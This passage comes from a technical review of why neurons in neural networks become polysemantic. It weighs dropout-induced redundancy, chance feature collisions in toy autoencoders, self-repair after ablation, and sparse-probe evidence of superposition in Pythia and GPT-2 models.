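Without the threshold, the two codes have the same expected squared error. The aligned code has a squared error of 1 in one case out of four. In the sign-pattern code, all four estimates are off by 0.25, so the squared error is always $4 \times 0.0625 = 0.25$. In general, the squared error after an erasure equals the square of the erased neuron's value. Its average over the four neurons is $\lVert h \rVert^2/4$, which doesn't change under rotation. The sign patterns replace an occasional large error with a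 constant small one, which helps only if the readout can remove small errors.

The protection weakens when several features are active. Features 1 and 2 together give the activation vector $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, and features 3 and 4 together give $(1, 0, -1, 0)$. If dropout erases neuron 3, both vectors become $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and no decoder can distinguish them. For any pair of active features, the sign-pattern code fails when dropout erases one particular neuron of the four. The aligned code still does worse, because erasing either of two neurons loses one of the two features.

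Sharing neurons brings no advantage in this example when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. With only two features, each can have two neurons to itself, with the directions $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.71, 0.71)$. If one feature is active and dropout erases one neuron, the active feature's readout is still at least 0.5, so it is always detected with the threshold. Without the threshold, the expected squared error is 0.125. Using $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two features gives the same detection and error, but makes every neuron polysemantic.

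The sign-pattern code is also a basis rotation, because its four directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Noise explains why a network would learn this code, and rotation describes its geometry, so two of the explanations that Bereska and Gavves list apply to the same weights. We therefore cannot tell whether noise caused a set of features just from finding that they are orthogonal and not aligned with the neurons. The sizes of the entries might help, because a thresholded readout benefits from equal entries, which limit the damage that any one erasure can do, whereas the entries of a randomly rotated direction vary widely.

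### Spectra of activations

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks by measuring how the variance of a layer's activations spreads over its principal components. In a highly redundant code, the activation vectors vary along only a few directions, so the variance falls steeply from one component to the next. A code without redundancy uses all the directions, so the variance falls more gradually. They fitted a power law to components 10 to 50, with the variance of the $k$-th component proportional to $k^{-s}$, so a larger $s$ means a steeper fall.

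They used an image autoencoder built on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They describe its training inconsistently. In the main text, the baseline network is trained on ImageNet photographs without dropout, but the methods section describes pretraining on ImageNet and then training on the smaller CIFAR-10 images with a dropout rate of 0.2. In the baseline, $s$ was slightly above 1 in the early layers, below 1 in the middle and above 1 again at the end.

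Higher dropout rates, up to 80%, generally produced steeper spectra. In the middle and late layers, they also produced a step, where variance was high along some components and then fell suddenly. A linear error-correcting code would have a similar but sharper step. Random combinations of neurons also accounted for more of the variation in the input when dropout was higher, as expected if information is spread over many neurons.

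These results are good evidence that dropout makes a code more redundant, but weak evidence about polysemanticity, because a rotation leaves the spectrum unchanged. Suppose 100 independent features with equal variance each have three neurons that respond to nothing else, in a layer of 300. The spectrum then has 100 equal values followed by 200 zeros, a perfect step, although every neuron is monosemantic. Rotating the layer makes its neurons polysemantic but gives the same spectrum. The argument is about how many features each neuron responds to, which Marshall and Kirchner did not measure.

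They also measured the spectrum of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. $s$ stayed below 1 at every depth, which suggests little redundancy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1 (Liu, Bauer and Manning, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). The spectrum alone doesn't show what difference dropout made, because that would require a comparison with a version of GPT-2 XL trained at another rate.

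Marshall and Kirchner had GPT-4 explain random projections of each layer's activations in the same model, and compared the explanations' scores with those that Bills and colleagues had published for neurons. Neuron scores were high in the first layers, fell until about two-thirds of the way through the network and then rose. Scores for random projections showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the neuron basis is more useful in some layers than in others, but the comparison is rough because a different model simulated the activations for the random projections.

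### Effective features under dropout

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested how dropout affects the number of features that a layer represents. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations. Learned direction $k$ has the coefficient $a_k$ on each input, and its share of the total activity is

$$\pi_k = \frac{\sum_{\text{inputs}} |a_k|}{\sum_{j}\sum_{\text{inputs}} |a_j|}$$

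The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

For four directions, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 4 when their shares are equal and 2.6 when their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The measure therefore gives less weight to directions that are rarely or weakly active.

Bereska and colleagues interpret $n_{\text{eff}}$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and define superposition as $n_{\text{eff}}/m > 1$. If superposition is instead defined as features overlapping but remaining recoverable, it can occur even when $n_{\text{eff}}/m$ is below 1. For example, four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 must overlap in a layer of three neurons, but $n_{\text{eff}}/m$ is about 0.85.

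To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy autoencoders that compressed 20 features into five neurons at different levels of sparsity. Reference values calculated directly from the weights had a correlation of 0.94 with values estimated through sparse autoencoders, so under these conditions the measure tracks differences between networks well. They recommend using it for comparisons rather than as an absolute count of features, because the result depends on how the sparse autoencoder is trained.

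The dropout experiment used a task called multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 bits, divided among three tasks, and a three-entry code that selects one task. The network must determine whether the number of ones among that task's four bits is odd or even. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They repeated each configuration with five random seeds and trained three sparse autoencoders for each.

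As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The decline was sharp in narrow networks and weaker in wide ones. The number should have risen if redundancy simply made neurons more polysemantic and polysemanticity were a sign of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues propose that redundancy uses up capacity. If each feature needs several neurons to survive dropout, fewer features fit into the same layer, and the network leaves out the less essential ones. A narrow network runs out of capacity sooner, which fits the results. On this account, dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition.

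This explanation is an interpretation of the results, since the experiment did not measure how many neurons each feature used or how many features each neuron helped represent. Bereska and colleagues rely on Marshall and Kirchner for the claim that dropout increases polysemanticity, but Marshall and Kirchner did not measure polysemanticity either. Accuracy also fell as dropout rose, so the networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task.

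Dropout may also affect the measure in other ways. The entropy formula assumes that learned directions contribute independent information, and Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when several directions encode the same thing. The experiment aimed to create exactly this redundancy. The sparse autoencoders also used a fixed penalty on their coefficients, so a change in the scale of the activations could alter the count even if the features stayed the same. Bereska and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and exploratory.

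### Compensation without dropout

Language models can withstand damage even if they were trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. They then disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the one it produced on a different prompt.

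Researchers measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word before and after disabling a layer. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers normally lowered the preferred word's score, but they lowered it less after a layer was disabled. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

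Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that took over when others failed, and suggested dropout as the cause. McGrath and colleagues' result shows that dropout is not necessary for such compensation. They regard it as disproving the earlier suggestion, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2, which was trained with it. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components, which would act as a natural form of dropout, and mention superposition as another possible cause.

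Some compensation for a disabled component does not require a spare copy of it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Later components compensated for many of the heads, but only partly, and the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining contributions.

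Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the rest is not a backup either. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually weakened the signal in these neurons. Most of the components they tested responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough to switch it on.

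Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the main signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. In the intact model, a counterweight typically works against the main signal, so weakening the signal also removes some of this opposition, which looks like a repair. The proportions may not hold for the whole model, because the researchers selected components whose weights were already linked to words for truth and falsity.

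*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) still describes backups. It removes the components that mainly produce a behaviour and identifies others that had little effect before the removal but become important after it. Whether such components are backups or counterweights matters here because only a backup has to store information redundantly.

McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so even a true backup would be weak evidence about polysemantic neurons. Two layers that can do the same job are different from one feature spread over several neurons of a single layer. Their result does suggest that redundancy can arise without dropout, so a model trained without dropout could still have it.

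### Dropout in language-model pretraining

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which date from 2018 to 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the developers of more recent open models such as LLaMA report no dropout. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once, so they overfit little.

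Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps under these conditions. They trained BERT and two versions of the language model Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at dropout rates of up to 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also made the models worse.

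The BERT models also gave indirect evidence of redundancy. Liu and colleagues tried to change individual facts in them with MEND, which learns to make small, targeted changes to a network's weights. After enough training, MEND succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. They hypothesise that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of each fact, so an edit can miss some. However, they did not look for these copies, and a second editing method, which changes activations instead of weights, worked equally well with and without dropout.

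Dropout may also affect how layers interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly cancels the contribution of the one before it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout may explain this difference, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 both have dropout blocks after their attention and MLP layers. But these model families differ in many other ways, and knowing that a model has a dropout block is not enough to tell what dropout rate its developers used.

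Dropout therefore remains a possible cause of polysemantic neurons in GPT-2, the source of many of the best-studied examples, but it cannot explain polysemantic neurons in models trained without it. Random selection of training examples and rounding errors also add noise to training, but they do not erase neurons, so the estimates $C(1-q)^N$ and $C(1-q)$ do not apply to them. They could still affect which features end up on the same neuron by chance.

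## Features that share a neuron by chance

A network's weights are random before training, so each neuron responds slightly to some features. If one neuron happens to respond more than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes, training can strengthen both responses until the neuron represents both features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues named this effect in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) and showed in a toy model that it can produce polysemantic neurons even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

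Chance sharing happens when each feature concentrates on a single neuron and two features end up on the same one. Dropout instead encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. Researchers often group chance sharing with the redundancy that dropout produces, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the two as separate explanations.

### A toy model with neurons to spare

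Lecomte and colleagues adapted the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which computes $h = Wf$ and $\hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h)$. They removed the biases and gave the layer at least as many neurons as features ($d \le m$). The training data consisted of $d$ inputs, each with exactly one active feature, whose value was 1. They added L1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the activations' absolute values.

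When only feature $i$ is active, the activation vector is $w_i$ and the output for feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)$. The total loss is therefore

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

where $\lVert w_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $w_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is smallest when $w_i$ has length 1, and the second penalises positive overlap with other features.

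One good solution gives every feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1. Another puts two features on the same neuron, with weights of 1 and −1, like the opposite pairs in the original toy autoencoder. Both solutions have the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour monosemantic neurons over these shared ones.

### How one neuron wins each feature

The initial weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so every feature starts out spread over all the neurons. Apart from constant factors, gradient descent then changes each feature direction at the rate

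$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = (1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,w_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,w_j - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

Leave out the middle term, which represents interference, for the moment. The first term enlarges every entry of $w_i$ in proportion to its size, while the last shrinks every nonzero entry by the same absolute amount. An entry therefore grows if its absolute value is above the threshold

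$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

and shrinks if it is below. The length of $w_i$ changes slowly compared with its entries, and setting its rate of change to zero gives $\theta \approx \lVert w_i\rVert^2 / \lVert w_i\rVert_1$.

Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45 on three neurons. The threshold is about $0.995/1.7 = 0.59$, so the largest weight grows and the other two shrink. The gaps between the weights widen by the same factor. By the time the smallest weight reaches zero, the others are about 0.93 and 0.37, and the threshold has risen to 0.77. The second weight then shrinks to zero too, leaving the feature on one neuron with a weight close to 1.

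With many neurons, the same process removes the feature from one neuron after another, and a tiny initial advantage can decide which neuron keeps it. Lecomte and colleagues show that, without interference, the number of neurons that still carry a feature falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)^2$ with training time $t$, so only one remains after a time of order $1/\lambda$.

### Which collisions survive

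Interference is weak at first because two random directions in a wide layer are almost orthogonal, the ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and training shrinks the positive ones exponentially. Each feature therefore concentrates on a neuron almost independently of the others. Interference becomes important only when two features, $i$ and $j$, have both concentrated on the same neuron $k$. Their inner product is then $w_{ki}w_{kj}$, and the outcome depends on its sign.

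If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other. Training reduces both weights, and the smaller one falls proportionally faster. At least one weight soon reaches zero, and another neuron has to represent its feature. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision.

If the two features have opposite signs at the neuron, the ReLU sets the false outputs to zero, so no force separates the features. This benign collision lasts, and the neuron remains polysemantic. A neuron in this model can represent at most two features, one for each sign.

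Lecomte and colleagues explain collisions less rigorously than concentration. They have no theorem for how all three terms act together, and they cannot predict how often the neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature ends up representing it.

The benign collision also depends on neurons that can take negative values. A ReLU would set a negative activation to 0, erasing the feature with the negative weight. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing could be harmless in other ways, for example if two features never occur in the same context and the network uses the context to tell them apart.

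### Counting the collisions

If each feature picks one of $m$ neurons uniformly at random, any two features pick the same neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2m}$$

Half of these pairs have opposite signs, so Lecomte and colleagues predict about $d^2/(4m)$ polysemantic neurons at the end of training.

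| Features | Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 24.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 256 | 127.5 | 63.8 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

They tested the prediction by training the model on 256 features with between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. Every trained weight was either 0 or close to 1 or −1.

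The formula's estimate would be too high for the narrowest layer if each feature landed on a neuron at random and stayed there. Some neurons would receive three or more features, which the formula counts as several pairs, and only about 40 of the 256 neurons would receive features of both signs. But when features of the same sign collide on a neuron, the weaker one moves elsewhere. If each neuron has room for one positive and one negative feature, and the 256 features fill these 512 places at random, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is 63.9, almost exactly what the formula gives.

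The number of collisions falls only as $1/m$, so the width has to approach the square of the number of features before collisions become unlikely. For 10,000 features, that is about 100 million neurons. Adding one neuron for each excess feature would give the layer as many neurons as features, but some features would still share a neuron by chance.

Lecomte and colleagues suggest intervening during training instead. An engineer could duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. The copies might then drift apart until each represents one feature. They do not test this suggestion in their report.

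### Noise in place of the penalty

L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in practice, so the mechanism would matter little if it depended on them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

Noise can replace the penalty only if it favors concentrating a feature on one neuron. If every neuron receives independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Rotating the code then does not change how the noise affects it, so the noise does not favor aligning features with individual neurons.

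If the noise on each neuron is instead either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, a readout from a single neuron with a weight of 1 has an error of exactly $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$. Spreading the same feature over four neurons with weights of one half gives the same error variance, but the error reaches $2\sigma$ in one case out of 16. If another feature is active and its overlap with this one is $-\sigma$, the ReLU removes all the noise from the single-neuron readout, but the spread-out readout still gives a false value of $\sigma$ in that one case. Training therefore favors concentrating the feature on one neuron, and the random initial weights can determine which one.

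This noise can make sharing a neuron better than using separate ones. If the dog and aeroplane features have separate neurons with no bias, noise on the aeroplane neuron produces a false output half the time when no aeroplane is present. If they share a neuron with opposite signs, a dog sets the neuron to 1, and noise smaller than 1 cannot make it negative, so the aeroplane output stays at 0. In such a model, chance determines which features share a neuron, but the sharing lowers the loss. A negative bias could remove this advantage by suppressing the false outputs from separate neurons.

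### Features that occur together

The main objection to the toy model came from a commenter on the forum where Lecomte and colleagues published their first report. The commenter pointed out that the training data never contain two active features at once, so a benign collision does not increase the loss. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero with enough training, if features were independently active with some reasonable probability.

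Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on this assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also agreed that it would be useful to vary how often features occur together and measure the effect.

When two independent on/off features share a neuron, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. At $p = 0.01$, this is 0.0002. Separate neurons would reduce the error to zero, so co-occurrence makes sharing worse than separation when neurons are available.

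But training may get stuck in a solution where two features share a neuron. Suppose one of the features turns by a small angle $\phi$ towards an unused neuron. The L1 penalty rises in proportion to $\phi$, while the error from co-occurrence falls only in proportion to $\phi^2$. For small enough $\phi$, the total loss therefore rises, and gradient descent turns the feature back. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while both are still spread over many neurons, or training noise would have to turn one of them far enough that turning it further lowers the loss. Either could happen, so the commenter's prediction is plausible, but the error from co-occurrence is not enough to guarantee it.

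The commenter also asked why the model needs L1 regularization, since sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss with or without it. Lecomte and colleagues replied that the model would have no privileged basis without the penalty. Every neuron would then respond to every feature, as in any rotated code, and no feature could be meaningfully assigned to a particular neuron. Another reader asked whether the features in the experiments were aligned with the neurons. They were, because each feature had one trained weight close to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Basis rotation therefore cannot explain these polysemantic neurons.

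### Equal loss, different neurons

In an earlier experiment, several features were active at once and the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at a time. The network's input was 64 numbers, each a fixed random mixture of all the features, and it had to recover the 512 original values with a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons.

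To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the ratio exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached nearly the same loss but had very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these solutions are separate minima with no path of equal loss between them. If there were such a path, they would expect the networks to keep changing after the loss levelled off.

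The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which suppress weak interference, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started new networks with an average bias of −1. At first no neuron responded to anything, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until learning began. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with similar loss. Each retained 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs. Together, these neurons made a linear correction to the output.

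The result supports part of what Lecomte and colleagues propose. Even when features co-occur and neurons are plentiful, the starting point and course of training can determine whether neurons are polysemantic. A second task, computing absolute values, provides stronger evidence, because training often ended at a polysemantic solution even though the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

However, it does not confirm the collision mechanism. The polysemantic neurons responded to many features at once, not to two with opposite signs, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the neurons in the most polysemantic networks computed. The features were also mixed before they reached the network, since 64 inputs carried 512 features. L1 regularization made these networks more monosemantic, probably because the hidden ReLU prevents two features from sharing a neuron with opposite signs,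 so features that concentrate on single neurons have to separate.

Network width also had an effect. Jermyn and colleagues compared ordinary networks with more monosemantic ones that had started with negative biases. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better with more than 512. They tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. This fits the change at 512 neurons, but it does not explain why ordinary training produced so many polysemantic neurons in networks with 1,024.

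*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) offers another explanation for polysemantic neurons in a layer that has more neurons than it needs. If a network represents each feature with a set of several neurons, there are many more ways to choose overlapping sets than separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to end at an overlapping code. For example, four features with two neurons each need only eight neurons, but if each pair is drawn at random from a layer of 16, all four pairs are separate only 16% of the time. This argument depends on the number of available solutions, not on a race between neurons. It also assumes that training reaches the different solutions about equally easily, and the bias experiments of Jermyn and colleagues show that this assumption can fail.

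### Sharing that recurs across models

If chance at initialization decided which pairs of features share a neuron, the same pair should rarely share one in two separately trained networks. For two networks with the same 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons each, the toy model predicts that about 250 pairs share a neuron in each network, but only 0.125 pairs on average do so in both, so even one match would be unusual.

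In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of directions that had unrelated meanings but overlapped in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, two small language models. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 learned directions and measured the overlap of two directions by their cosine, the inner product after rescaling both to length 1. To compare meanings, they had a language model describe each direction and measured how similar the descriptions were.

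There were 459,229 feature pairs with a cosine above 0.4, a description similarity below 0.2 and a similar counterpart in the other model. Two language models then judged whether each pair had some less obvious connection, such as a shared situation or a causal link. At least one found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini compared 3,800 overlapping pairs with pairs that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. It chose the overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

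Connections between features can be hard to recognise. Both judges called one pair, Beethoven and frustration, unrelated. Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention his suffering and deafness, so the two features could occur together in the training data.

They also tested whether the overlaps carry over to larger models. They placed text that activates one feature before a prompt and checked whether words related to an overlapping feature entered the model's 30 most likely next words. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, words about science entered the top 30 in 48.2% of cases after text from strongly overlapping features, compared with 42.2% after random text. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct the rates were almost equal, at 20.4% and 20.2%, and several other types of feature showed no clear transfer.

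Gong and colleagues conclude that their results challenge theories that treat polysemanticity as an incidental by-product of training, and they cite the work of Lecomte and colleagues and of Marshall and Kirchner as examples. Independent random choices cannot explain overlaps that recur systematically, so the results are evidence that chance did not cause those overlaps. Correlations in the text are a more likely cause, because the models learn from similar language and Prieto and colleagues found that toy autoencoders gave overlapping directions to words that occur together.

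The evidence is less direct for the collision mechanism. Gong and colleagues selected pairs with positive overlap, but training in the toy model separates same-sign pairs, and the pairs that survive point in opposite directions (cosine −1). Their cross-model comparison also matched directions and descriptions, not neurons, so it does not show whether the same features share single neurons in both models. The number of matches is hard to judge by itself, because 32,768 directions form about 537 million pairs and many features have similar descriptions.

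A separate measurement fits the toy model badly. Gong and colleagues grouped directions with similar descriptions and counted how many groups each neuron was strongly connected to. Neurons with one or two groups made up more than a third of the strongly connected neurons, but a few were connected to more than 500. Collisions between opposite signs can put at most two features on a neuron, so they cannot produce the neurons connected to hundreds of groups. They could still account for some of the neurons with two groups, and recurring pairs elsewhere in the model would not rule that out.

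## Evidence of superposition in trained networks

A shortage of neurons could produce a neuron that responds to hundreds of unrelated things, while chance collisions could not. Researchers have reported superposition in trained networks based on quite different findings, most of which fit more than one explanation.

| Finding | Could rotation produce it? | Could training noise? | Could chance collisions? | Could a shortage of neurons? |
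|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond to unrelated features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature directions overlap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions | No | No | No | Yes |

Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension. Its value is definite only for a given type of decoder, feature distribution and permitted error. A packing degree above 1 directly supports the capacity explanation if the features vary independently. Strongly correlated features can outnumber a layer's dimensions even when the layer isn't short of them.

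### Counting the meanings of a neuron

Polysemanticity is the easiest of these findings to document. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. *DPMI* replaces such counts with a continuous score. It fits a statistical mixture model for each neuron and scores the neuron by the number of components and how different they are. Across six architectures, language models scored as more polysemantic than vision models. The score had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the known answer on a toy benchmark, but only 0.255 on a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, so the comparison between language and vision models is tentative.

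Some apparent polysemanticity in language models may come from the words themselves. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active for both a financial bank and a river bank might respond to the word "bank", whatever it means. They took 407 ambiguous words from a corpus with human-labelled word meanings. They measured how similar MLP neuron activations were for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did.

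They summarise the difference in a ratio, where $M$ is the average overlap for each kind of pair:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

If a shared word adds an amount $A$ to the overlap and a shared meaning adds $B$, the ratio is $(A - B)/(A + B)$. In Llama-2-70B the ratio was 0.45, so the shared word accounted for about 72% of the combined effect. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

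Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this effect does not simply come from the input embeddings, since the ratio is 0.71 for GPT-2's embeddings and slightly higher in the first layer. But the ratio is below 0.71 in every later layer, so much of the overlap in those layers could be what remains of the embeddings after the model has begun to compute the meaning.

The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons depends on the measure. Ait Hou and Hwa examined pairs of inputs containing ambiguous words. When both inputs activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron, they shared a word in about 57% of cases. Correcting for neurons that detect particular words removed 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2's layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a conservative estimate, but about nine in ten of the flagged neurons still count as polysemantic. They do not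 deny that superposition exists.

### Word pairs in the Pythia models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in a case where a shared word cannot explain the result. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons to predict a property of the input. With $k = 1$, a probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. They tested more than 100 features in the MLP hidden layers of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

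One set of probes tested for 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. The probes had to distinguish each expression from word pairs that contained only one of its words. Many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they responded to many unrelated phrases.

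One neuron in the smallest model, for example, responded to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven". Its strongest activations were misleading, because 16 of the top 20 examples in a search of 10 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Several neurons that each respond to unrelated phrases can together identify a single phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, some of which activated it more strongly. But few other inputs activated all three at once, and the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

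A simplified code shows how many features this method can fit into a layer. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each word pair activates a different set of three. There are 161,700 possible sets, and any two share at most two neurons. If only one word pair is present and each neuron it activates has the value 1, the three neurons for that pair add up to 3, while those for any other pair add up to at most 2. A threshold of 2.5 on these sums therefore identifies which of the 161,700 pairs is present. This works because only one word pair can end at a given position in a text, which makes word pairs about as favourable to superposition as features can be.

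The experiment gives good evidence that features share neurons in a real language model in a way that leaves at least some of the features recoverable. Gurnee and colleagues believe it was the first such example. They tested 21 expressions, while each MLP layer of the 1-billion-parameter model they used for the examples has 8,192 neurons, so they did not count more features than neurons. The claim that features outnumber neurons is an inference from the enormous number of common phrases, and it depends on the model representing a large share of them separately.

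A probe may also need several neurons when the feature is not in superposition. A model might have separate neurons for football players, hockey players and other athletes, each with one meaning. A probe for "athlete" would then do badly with one neuron and well with several, just as it would if the feature were in superposition. Researchers can test for this by checking whether different neurons respond to different athletes. That check doesn't work for a feature such as "living female football player", which a model might represent by activating three monosemantic neurons together. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues' wider search of the text helps to rule out this explanation, because it showed that the individual neurons respond to unrelated phrases.

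They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In their idealised code for word pairs, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them off unless enough of the right evidence is present. They found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers and concluded that these layers use much more superposition than later ones. However, negative biases are not specific to superposition. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases.

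### Neurons for French and Go

If features compete for limited capacity, important ones should be more likely to have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expected this of context features, such as whether a passage is in French or a file contains Python code. These features matter for predicting many tokens in a row, so interference with them would make many predictions worse.

The probes did find neurons that seemed to represent one context each, mostly in the middle layers. One was active for French text and another for US patent office documents. A third responded to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use it.

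To test whether the models use such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed individual neurons at zero and measured the change in prediction loss. Disabling the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, disabling one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 MLP neurons and the smaller one 12,000, so the larger model may spread the same work over more neurons.

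These ablations concern context neurons. The "social security" result shows that the feature can be read with a simple sum, but no matching test checked whether later layers use that sum. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature by strength. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of their scale, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

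It is also hard to show that the context neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron responds to French names in English text, and many code neurons do not activate on code comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would miss it.

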